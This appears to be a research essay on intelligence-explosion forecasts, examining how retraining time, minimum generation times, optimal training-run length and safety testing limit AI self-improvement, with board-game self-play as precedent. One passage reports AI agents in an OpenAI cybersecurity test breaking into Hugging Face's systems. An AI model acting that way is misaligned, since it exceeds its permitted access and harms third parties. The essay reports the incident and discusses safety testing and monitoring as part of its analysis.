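If anything, retraining seems to make an extreme explosion slightly more likely, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Davidson and Houlden's main results, which also leave out retraining, are 57% and 18%, so drawing new random values alone moves the figures by about a point. There are specific reasons why retraining, though an extra obstacle, doesn't visibly lower the odds.

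The correction for retraining weakens deceleration as well as acceleration. Davidson and Houlden argue that when progress slows, developers have time for longer training runs, which produce more capable models and make the slowdown less severe. This applies to every simulated explosion, since each one eventually slows once r drops below 1 as software approaches its limits.

The runs that fit ten years of progress into one have to go far into that region. At the median, the model leaves room for 11 years' worth of progress after full automation. Using up ten of them brings even an initial r of 3.6, the top of the range, down to about 0.3. At that point, with p at 0.3, each doubling takes 53% longer than the last without the retraining correction and 30% longer with it. The correction also means that no doubling can take more than twice as long as the one before, however close software is to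 its limits.

Retraining has a small effect on acceleration by comparison. With r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one if retraining is included, and 88% if it is not. At the median r of 1.2, the difference is negligible.

Slower progress plausibly leaves time for longer training, but it is much less plausible that longer training softens the approach to a hard limit on what any software can do with a fixed set of chips. A version of the model that damped only the acceleration would give lower odds of ten years of progress in one year, though probably only slightly lower.

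The variant also counts every doubling of software as progress. Under the N + 1 rule, when N = 5, one doubling in six shortens training runs instead of making models more capable. Going by the appendix's description, Davidson and Houlden changed only the exponent, so those doublings still count towards the three or ten years of progress. If they didn't count, three years of progress would take about 29 doublings rather than 24.

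A bigger omission is that the model has no training time in days or months. The correction describes how training time changes relative to its starting value, so the output is the same whether the first run after full automation takes three months or three days. Davidson and Houlden write that they allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speed-up. The researchers they surveyed may have considered it, but none of the methods they list includes a separate figure for it.

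In the variant with retraining, ten years of overall progress has a 14% chance of happening within four months. That much progress requires 80 doublings of software, or one every day and a half. If each new model took in ten doublings' worth of improvements, the developer would have to design and train eight generations in that time, at about 15 days each. Under sudden automation, with training runs that still last 100 days, the developer would have time for one generation.

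The variant therefore shows that retraining hardly affects the forecast if training time is in proportion to the pace of research when the explosion begins and remains so afterwards. It provides no evidence that this condition will hold. For a developer that starts with long training runs, Davidson's earlier spreadsheet is the better guide, although it is cruder in other ways.

### The price of a shorter run

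Suppose halving training time takes c doublings of software, rather than exactly one as assumed so far. By the same reasoning, the pace of the loop then doubles every N + c doublings. At N = 5, the explosion takes 37% longer than it would without retraining if c = 2, and almost twice as long if c = 5. The loop still accelerates for any fixed c. It stops accelerating only if c keeps rising until no gain in software can shorten the training run. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects training time to reach such a limit.

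There are several reasons to think that halving training time means giving up more than one doubling of software. One comes from the units of the main model. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many extra parallel copies of a researcher an improvement is worth. They estimate that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of copies when it goes into a more capable model. A developer that uses it to halve training time instead gives up both doublings. The net loss may be less than two, because a model that needs half the computation to train may also need less to run, which would let the developer run more copies.

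Davidson also warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training doesn't divide well among the chips. A training run is a long series of updates to the weights, each starting from the result of the last. If a better algorithm needs only half as many updates, the run takes half as long. But if it halves the computation in each update and needs just as many updates, the developer has to spread less work over the same number of chips. The chips then spend a larger share of their time exchanging results, so the run time falls by less than half.

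Another concern, which underlies Eth and Davidson's concession about r, is that shorter training runs use less physical compute. On a fixed set of chips, a run that takes half as long uses half as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important innovations bring larger gains at larger scales, so a developer that keeps shrinking its runs would lose part of those gains. The estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing, so they may be too high for a period in which runs shrink.

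In a footnote on the limits of software, Davidson and Houlden explain that their limit of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude refers to making models better with a given amount of training compute. They think there may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, since at some point there is too little computation to train a capable system at all. The N + 1 rule relies on this second kind of improvement every time it shortens a training run, yet the retraining variant applies one limit to both kinds.

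*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the single scale for software, which hides this distinction, with a model of research as a collection of tasks. It also separates the compute that runs the AI researchers (inference) from the compute that trains them.

 

If a system can't do some research tasks no matter how many copies run, then training equally capable models faster doesn't help with those tasks. A developer would have to choose between speed and capability based on what was limiting its research, and how much it gave up by shortening a training run would change as the explosion went on.

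Davidson assumes that research and training alternate, which makes retraining look worse than it is, because in practice researchers keep working while the next model trains. This overlap removes the idle time, but discoveries still can't improve the workforce until they are used to train a new model. If a developer trains models back to back in three-month runs, a discovery made just before a run starts reaches the workforce three months later, while one made just after the start takes almost six months because it has to wait for the next run. The average delay is four and a half months, during which the researchers who build on the discovery are no more capable than before.

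*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this wait as an end-to-end delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity, separate from the strength of the feedback. The delay covers all the work of producing, evaluating, training and deploying a successor, so more efficient training shortens only part of it. In the twelve-month example, if testing and deployment took a further month that better software couldn't reduce, six doublings would shorten the cycle from 13 months to 7 rather than halving it to 6.5, and no number of doublings would bring it below one month.

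## Why growth without limit needs ever shorter generations

If some part of the cycle always takes at least a month, AI systems can go through at most twelve generations a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, because each generation might be far better than the last. But the basic model predicts that software becomes infinitely good on a definite date whenever r stays above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that such a date can exist only if the generation time, the time one full cycle takes, shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

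### Faster than exponential, with or without a final date

Ord begins with equations of the form Ȧ = f(A), where A is some measure of an AI system's capability and f describes how the rate of improvement depends on A.

If the rate is proportional to A, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If it is proportional to A raised to a power above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The curve then has a vertical asymptote, so A passes every finite level by a certain date. The basic model behaves this way when r is above 1.

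In Ord's example of a curve in between, Ȧ = A log A, growth is faster than exponential but A never becomes infinite. The table compares the three kinds of growth, with invented numbers chosen so that the first doubling always takes a month. In the last column, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before.

| Months | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, A log A | Doublings, with an asymptote |
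|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | infinitely many |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | – |

The A log A curve has no asymptote, yet it stays ahead of the last curve, which does have one, until about two days before the end of the fourth month.

To find out whether a curve has an asymptote, Ord adds up the time it needs for each small gain in capability. A gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is

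t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this total is finite, there is an asymptote. In the last column, the doublings take 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 months and so on, which add up to 4 months. For A log A, they take 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 months and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit.

Very few choices of f give growth between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. Ord thinks one of them, A log A, could arise if AI researchers learned a little from each other, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also separates the two kinds of growth. Ord adds an argument that this intermediate growth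 becomes the normal case once generations take time.

### Why bigger improvements are not enough

Suppose every generation takes 90 days and improves on the last by a finite amount that depends on how capable the last one was. Only a finite number of generations can be completed by any given date, so the total improvement by then is also finite. This holds for any rule that sets the size of the improvements.

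A system that starts at 1 and adds the square of its current level in each 90-day generation grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million on day 450. The equivalent continuous equation, Ȧ = A² with time measured in generations, reaches infinity on day 90, when the stepwise system has only doubled. In the continuous version, the first hour's improvement speeds up the second hour's research, so gains compound infinitely many times within what should be a single generation.

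Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date. If the first generation takes 90 days and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, the total is 90 + 63 + 44.1 + … = 90/(1 − 0.7) = 300 days, so they all fit. But if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time has no upper limit. The first ten generations take 264 days, the first hundred take 467 and the first thousand take 674.

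Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. The other requirement, that capability keeps rising past every level, is much easier to meet. It is enough to add the same small amount in each generation, or even to add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. An asymptote exists if and only if both conditions hold, so far exceeding one can't make up for missing the other.

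Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop of this kind in 1985. If computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers are themselves programs that run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years. Eth and Davidson's ever shorter training runs follow the same pattern.

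### What a seven-day minimum does

If no generation in the 70% example can take less than seven days, the first eight still take 90, 63, 44, 31, 22, 15, 11 and 7.4 days, and finish at about day 283. The ninth would take 5.2 days without the minimum, so it and every later generation take seven. Only two of these finish in the 17 days left before day 300, whereas infinitely many would without the minimum.

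Progress after day 283 depends on how much each generation improves the system. If each one doubles capability, the system is 256 times better when generations reach their minimum length, and it then doubles every week. This is ordinary exponential growth, and by the end of the first year the system has improved about 500,000-fold. If each generation adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each generation multiplies capability by more than the last, growth stays faster than exponential but still has no vertical asymptote.

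Ord finds the steady multiplication quite plausible, and sketches how an explosion might unfold on that basis. Human research first drives exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls from human towards machine timescales, and the growth rate climbs. Once generation time can fall no further, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off as the system approaches some limit on its capability.

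### Doubling time can hide the generation time

Most of the models use the software doubling time, which equals the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. In the example with squares, the first generation contains one doubling, which takes 90 days. The fifth generation also takes 90 days but contains almost eleven doublings, or one every eight days.

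In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 3, the fifth doubling takes 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 81 days in total. They acknowledge that they treat growth as continuous when it should come in small steps. This introduces little error if the steps are short compared with the doublings, but a training run that takes months is much longer than a 4.8-day doubling.

Davidson's spreadsheet with retraining has the same gap. In the spreadsheet, each day's training immediately makes the researchers slightly better, and there is no minimum time for a cycle of improvement, so software still becomes infinitely good.

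A continuous equation can include that minimum if today's rate of improvement depends on capability some fixed time T ago:

Ȧ(t) = f(A(t − T))

During the next T days, the right-hand side contains only past values, which are finite, so A stays finite. The same reasoning applies to each later period of T days.

The argument applies only if every improvement takes some time to help the researchers. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026), a mathematics paper, finds that solutions can still reach infinity in finite time when the delay is spread over a range of past times. AI research has some very short feedback loops, such as an agent rewriting its own software tools, which can take seconds. Ord answers that such loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept redesigning its tools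 without changing its underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. This seems right, though it is a judgement about AI research rather than a mathematical result.

### A speed limit set by the delay

Ord's result rules out infinity but doesn't say how fast a loop with a fixed delay can go. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, supplies a limit. Burtsev asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI research capability. Some fraction of it, χ, survives evaluation, training and deployment and raises research productivity with strength a. Meanwhile further progress gets harder at a rate σ. The ratio

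R = χa/σ

works like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, the extra improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and below 1 it fades. The delay τ does not appear in the ratio, so a long development cycle can't by itself turn a self-amplifying loop into a fading one.

The delay does limit the speed. If v is the current pace of progress, the extra improvement grows at a rate λ that satisfies

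λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

(This λ is a growth rate, unlike the λ in Forethought's equations.) As research gets faster, vσ becomes very large and λ approaches ln(R)/τ. In other words, the improvement can multiply by at most R per delay, no matter how much research takes place. Solving the equation for an R of 2 and a delay of six months gives these times for the extra improvement to double:

| Relative pace of research | With no delay | With a six-month delay |
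|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 years | 7.6 years |
| 10 | 8.3 months | 15.6 months |
| 100 | 25 days | 7.1 months |
| 1,000 | 2.5 days | 6.1 months |

Retraining time hardly matters when research is slow, but it takes up almost all of each generation when research is fast. Speeding research up from 100 to 1,000 times its normal pace then saves only a month, so a developer would gain far more from shortening the retraining cycle than from adding researchers.

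Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of how much cheaper research tasks have become. If capability grows exponentially on that scale, the cost savings grow faster than exponentially, so the limit agrees with Ord's finding that a fixed delay allows very fast growth but no asymptote.

Other limits may take effect before this one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, because some experimental steps have to wait for earlier ones and a million AI researchers need a million different useful things to do. Better tools can raise the ceiling. If they raise it quickly enough, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. Otherwise, the explosion is slower, or automation only leads to faster exponential growth.

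A fixed delay can still allow a very abrupt change. In the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, AI goes from broad human-level competence to far beyond it in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years if AI gave no help with research. Research productivity in that scenario depends on AI capability half a year earlier, so the whole transition happens before any human-level system's work has fed back into research. The speedup comes from earlier, weaker systems. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate this kind of outcome, and no data support that value.

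### How much can happen before the minimum is reached

Probably nobody in the debate expects infinite intelligence. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on software, for example, rules it out. Ord's theorem would therefore be a weak objection if it refuted only that expectation. Ord accepts that a model with an asymptote could accurately describe a large part of an explosion before the model breaks down.

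A minimum generation time therefore matters only if it takes effect before AI has made large gains. The next table shows the 70% example with different minimums. The last two columns give the average improvement each generation would need to fit three or ten years of progress (24 or 80 software doublings, by Davidson and Houlden's figures) into the first year.

| Shortest generation | Reached on day | Generations in the first year | Doublings each, for three years of progress | Doublings each, for ten years of progress |
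|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 228 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 days | 283 | 19 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 297 | 80 | 0.3 | 1 |

By Forethought's figures, the one to two years between frontier models already cover four to eight software doublings. By that standard, three years of progress could fit into one year even if retraining took at least 30 days. Fitting in ten years of progress would require generations somewhat larger than today's, each discovered and trained within about a month. The researchers would have to do this without getting any better while they worked on each generation.

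The minimum also matters more when r is higher. In Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant, training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no lower bound. With the other parameters at their medians, an initial r of 1.2 raises the pace by only about 30% before the ceiling on software slows it down, so training runs hardly need to shrink after full automation. At an initial r of 2.5, the pace rises more than fortyfold, and a training run that started at 100 days would have to shrink to about two days. At 3.6, the pace rises more than 300-fold, and the same run would have to shrink to seven or eight hours. The most extreme forecasts therefore depend on there being almost no minimum.

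Even a modest speed-up could be dangerous, as Ord stresses. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

No one can tell from a few months of data which kind of growth is under way. If some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never lead to an asymptote if the pattern continued. The choice of measure can also mislead. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake goes to infinity if the system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, even though its intelligence is still finite. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

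## What decides how long a training run lasts

A model usually keeps improving, though more and more slowly, for as long as its developer trains it, so the developer decides when to stop. The generation time in Ord's argument is therefore partly the developer's choice, although some parts of it are hard to shorten.

### The best length for a fixed finishing date

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagined a developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date, T, and has to choose when to start. Starting early allows more days of training. Starting late allows better algorithms and chips, which the developer can't add once the run has begun. If the two together improve at a rate g, and L is the length of the run, the effective compute by date T is proportional to

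F = e^(g(T − L)) × L

The slope of F with respect to L is e^(g(T − L)) × (1 − gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. At that length, starting the run one day later improves the algorithms and chips by the same percentage as it shortens the run.

Because g is a continuous rate, it is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

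The original essay estimated that the longest worthwhile training run would last 3.6 years if only chips improve, and 6.5 months if algorithms and budgets improve too. Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of the calculation, because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started. Developers likewise have no reason to delay a run for any other improvement they can add midway.

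Newer figures for chips change the best run length only a little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, which shortens the best length to 8 months. The rate of algorithmic progress matters more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of roughly a factor of three to four a year, and a factor of four would give 6.7 months. Ho's guess of a factor of ten would give 4.4 months, though part of that gain probably comes from better data, which a developer can sometimes add during a run.

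### Faster software, shorter runs

With a fixed stock of chips, only software progress counts. If algorithms improve ten times as fast as Epoch AI's figure of threefold a year, g is 11 and the best length is about 33 days. In general, the best length is 1.44 times the software doubling time.

Missing the optimum by a moderate amount costs surprisingly little. A run that lasts x times the best length achieves x × e^(1 − x) of the best result, so a run half as long as it should be still gets 82% of the effective compute, and one twice as long gets 74%. Large errors are another matter:

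| Pace of software progress (threefold a year = 1) | Best length | Result of a 100-day run, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332 days | 61% |
| 3 | 111 days | 99% |
| 10 | 33 days | 40% |
| 30 | 11 days | 0.3% |

The formula gives developers a reason to halve training time whenever the pace of progress doubles, as Davidson's N + 1 rule assumes they do. When runs are back to back, a discovery takes one and a half runs on average to reach the AI workforce. The formula therefore suggests that, with runs of the best length, the workforce would trail the latest discoveries by a little over two software doublings, however fast progress is. If runs stayed at 100 days while software doubled every 23 days, the workforce would be six or seven doublings behind.

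The formula accounts only for what the developer has on the finishing date. In a feedback loop, a model that is ready sooner also starts doing research sooner, so the best run may be even shorter than the formula gives.

### How long runs last in practice

Training runs have been shorter than the optimal length, but they have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, based on 38 leading language models released after 2020. If that trend continues, runs would reach the optimal length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

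But developers don't seem to choose durations this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which grew out of a student research programme with Epoch AI, tested the model on 95 training runs. The longest took six months, which is consistent with all but the tightest limits the model implied. But the average run used chips two and a half years out of date. Even among the largest runs, longer ones got much more computation per dollar, so developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. Sevilla replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against what they would lose by releasing late, and that he still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

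So the formula works better as an upper limit than as a description of what companies do. This weakens the case for expecting runs to shorten as the formula predicts when progress speeds up, at least at first, while the losses from an overlong run are modest. If a run delivered only 0.3% of what it could have, the company would presumably notice and shorten later ones.

The best-known training durations are for older models. Epoch AI gives 72 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and about 100 days for GPT-4. For 2026, Chan and colleagues' estimate of three months or more is probably the best guide. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs (the usual chips for AI training) for GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run so far.

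Developers could train a model of GPT-4's size much faster today. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft data centre could complete 23 such runs a month. If the work divided perfectly among all its chips, each run would take a little over a day. Companies have instead used much of the extra capacity to train larger models.

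The time between model releases is a poor measure of generation time, because companies work on several models at once and can release a new version without repeating the pretraining. New models come out far more often than every three months. Segreto counted the flagship releases of seven companies in *The Release Clock* and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025. There were 23 releases in the first half of 2026, or about one per company every eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*) and GPT-6 Astra ten weeks later.

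A model generation also takes longer than its final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes that run as the last step of a long process in which companies try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of the final run and the model's announcement.

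### What more chips can't shorten

Updates to a model's weights must happen one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. Extra chips can't run these updates in parallel, but they let a developer use more examples for each one (a larger batch). This makes each update more accurate, so the model needs fewer of them. Past a point known as the critical batch size, however, adding more examples brings diminishing returns.

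McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that many kinds of training roughly follow the rule

(U/U_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

U is the number of updates and E is the total number of examples. U_min and E_min are the smallest values of U and E that could produce the same result. U never falls below U_min, however large the batch.

This rule helps estimate c, the number of software doublings needed to halve training time. Suppose the chips are fixed and each update already takes as little time as communication between chips allows. If better algorithms reduce the computation per example, the same chips can process a larger batch in the same time. The table starts with a run that uses 11 times the minimum number of updates, then halves the run's length three times.

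| Updates (minimum = 1) | Batch (critical size = 1) | Examples (minimum = 1) | Software doublings for this halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 1.1 | – |
| 5.5 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.75 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The first two halvings each require only a little more than the single doubling that the N + 1 rule assumes. The third requires more than two doublings, and a fourth is impossible because it would take the number of updates below the minimum. Researchers might lower the minimum, but that requires a different kind of discovery from reducing the compute needed to process each example.

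Communication delays set a related limit. In its study of how far training can scale, Epoch AI estimated that, on current equipment, the delays within each update would together cap a run at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations. This cap is 15 to 500 times as large as the biggest run it expected to be possible by 2030, so it hardly matters for runs that last many months.

However, the margin shrinks as runs get shorter. With an unchanged batch size, a run a tenth as long has time for a tenth of the updates. If the developer scales data and network size together, as usual, the run can put a tenth of the data through a network a tenth of the size. That takes a hundredth of the computation, when the chips could have done a tenth. Starting from a nine-month run, the margin would disappear at a length somewhere between 18 days and half a day. This calculation is crude, partly because smaller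 networks complete each update faster. But it suggests that runs of about a month are feasible on today's equipment, while the seven- or eight-hour runs in the most extreme forecasts may not be.

Reinforcement learning brings a different delay, since a model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt has been scored. Suppose a model needed 1,000 rounds of attempts, each building on the last. Training would last 42 days if each task took an hour, and almost three years if each took a day. Developers can reduce the delay by running the model faster, or by starting new attempts before the slowest old ones finish. Neither helps much if the task involves waiting for an experiment, as many tasks in AI research do.

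Faults also take up time. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook Meta kept while training its OPT model on 128 linked machines. Constant failures kept the team from training for more than a day or two without interruption. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, so most hardware faults cost them only the work since the last copy, but a bug can force them to throw away a half-finished run. AI may reduce these losses. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models did a significant part of the work of supervising training.

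### Testing and review

A developer has to test a new model before it can safely join the research workforce. OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how long this and related precautions can take. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, and did not restart one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

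OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further work at each stage: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour in internal use, and guarding against misuse after public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

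Only some of these delays slow the feedback loop. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it to the public, so a late release needn't delay the next generation. Pauses in training and tests before internal use do delay it, and they matter more as runs get shorter. A two-week delay adds 14% to a 100-day run but more than 40% to a 33-day run.

Extra computation is a much smaller problem than extra time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute the company needs. A quarter of one software doubling would make up for that. Automated researchers could also run many of the tests, but they couldn't speed up a decision that people insist on making themselves.

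### Improving a model without starting again

Most of these delays matter less if a developer can improve its AI researchers without a new training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They studied better prompts, access to tools, programs that guide a model through several steps, ways to choose among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. For each method, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

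Those gains are large for the resources they take, but they apply to particular benchmarks, and a developer can't simply multiply them together. Each is also a one-off, equivalent to two to four doublings of training compute, so researchers would have to keep finding new ones to sustain a feedback loop.

Distillation also saves time. The smaller model is quick to train and takes little compute to run, so a single long training run can lead to many more AI workers, though usually not more capable ones.

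Developers can go further by keeping the base model, the product of pretraining, and repeating only the post-training. OpenAI appears to do this. The reinforcement learning runs it held back in August were for future versions of Astra, so it was preparing successors before it released the first version. For these successors, the generation time depends on the length of a reinforcement learning run, not on pretraining.

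The scenario *AI 2027* describes an extreme case, a model called Agent-2 that never finishes training. Every day, its developer updates the weights using data that the previous day's version produced. The formula for the best length shows why this would be attractive. If a run could take in every new algorithm on the day of its discovery, the developer would have no reason to wait for better algorithms before starting, or to end the run once it had started.

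Parts of this are already possible. A reader of *The longest training run* pointed out in a comment that developers can resume a saved run with an improved learning method. People at EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models, have said that OpenAI switched hardware partway through training GPT-4. But a new architecture generally can't use the old weights, and a model that changed every day would also need a daily review, unless the developer could show that the training process itself was safe. In 2026, developers release a new version every couple of months, which is still less often than Agent-2 would be updated.

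New base models also still seem to matter. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a period when developers stopped scaling up pretraining so dramatically because they had run out of GPUs and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. It calls this a pause rather than a halt, and Astra fits that description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. On one set of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

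Since OpenAI changed all three things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from pretraining. But if another round of post-training could have produced the same gain, OpenAI would have had little reason to carry out its largest training run. A feedback loop that relied on post-training alone might therefore move quickly for a while, then have to wait months for the next base model.

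## Self-play and expert iteration as precedents for self-generated data

Post-training is quicker to repeat than pretraining. It also depends less on human writing, because in reinforcement learning a model learns mostly from its own attempts. If such learning could continue indefinitely, automated researchers wouldn't run short of data once they had surpassed the people they learned from. Board-game programs improved this way until they were far stronger than any human. Language models now learn in a similar way, but in published experiments their progress has tended to level off.

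### Generate, check, train

In each round of the loop, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a verifier picks out the good ones. A verifier is anything that checks an output automatically, such as a unit test or a proof checker. The developer then trains the model on the good attempts, and the improved model makes the attempts in the next round.

A model can learn from its own output because the best of several attempts is often better than its first. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 maths problems on each attempt, and makes 16 independent attempts at every problem. All 16 fail with probability 0.9^16, or 18.5%, so the model finds at least one correct solution to about 815 of the problems. About 1,600 of its 16,000 solutions are correct. Training on all 16,000 would leave its success rate at 10%. If a verifier discards the wrong ones, the model trains only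 on correct solutions, which cover most of the problems.

The added information comes from the verifier. When one attempt in ten is correct, each accepted solution carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information that the unfiltered output lacks. When nine in ten are correct, it carries only 0.15 bits. If the loop keeps using the same problems, the model therefore learns less and less as it gets better at solving them.

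The distribution of successes across problems also matters. If the model always solved 100 of the problems and never solved the other 900, it would still produce 1,600 correct solutions, but all of them would be for problems it could already solve. Verifier errors can also do a lot of damage. If the verifier accepted 5% of the wrong solutions in the original example, it would let through 720, and almost a third of the training data would be wrong.

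### Board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called their version of this loop expert iteration. They used it to train a program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network first plays against itself to produce a set of positions. For each position, a slower tree search simulates thousands of continuations to look for a better move than the network would choose. A new network then learns to predict the search's moves and guides the search in the next round.

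A search that used a trained network to suggest promising moves won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of 56%. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, from a line of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. It still won 59% when MoHex could run ten times as many simulations, and it was apparently still improving when training stopped.

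In each round, the new network can at best match the search it copies. Shorter rounds help because every improvement reaches the search sooner. Anthony and colleagues retrained after every 24,300 moves instead of every 243,000, while keeping earlier moves in the training set, and got substantially stronger play for the same number of network evaluations. Shorter generations would help AI developers for the same reason.

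DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go, on a far larger scale. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play, knowing only the rules. Training produced a candidate network about every six minutes. A candidate replaced the current best network as the generator of self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol.

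Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate strong human players. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The imitation-trained network remained better at predicting professional players' moves.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero updated a single network continually instead of replacing it only when a new version won a test match.

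| Program | Training time | Games played | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 4.9 million | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | – | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
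| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's training times are short partly because DeepMind used so many chips. It ran self-play games on 5,000 chips and trained the network on 64 of a newer type. One of the 5,000 would have needed about five years to generate the games that all of them produced in the nine hours of chess training.

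AlphaGo Zero still depended on search at the end of training. The 40-day version reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Search was still finding much better moves than the network chose alone, so there was still something to learn, although a network of that size may not have been able to absorb much more. Even in Go, DeepMind produced the strongest version by retraining from random play, using a network twice as deep as the three-day version's.

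### What games have that research lacks

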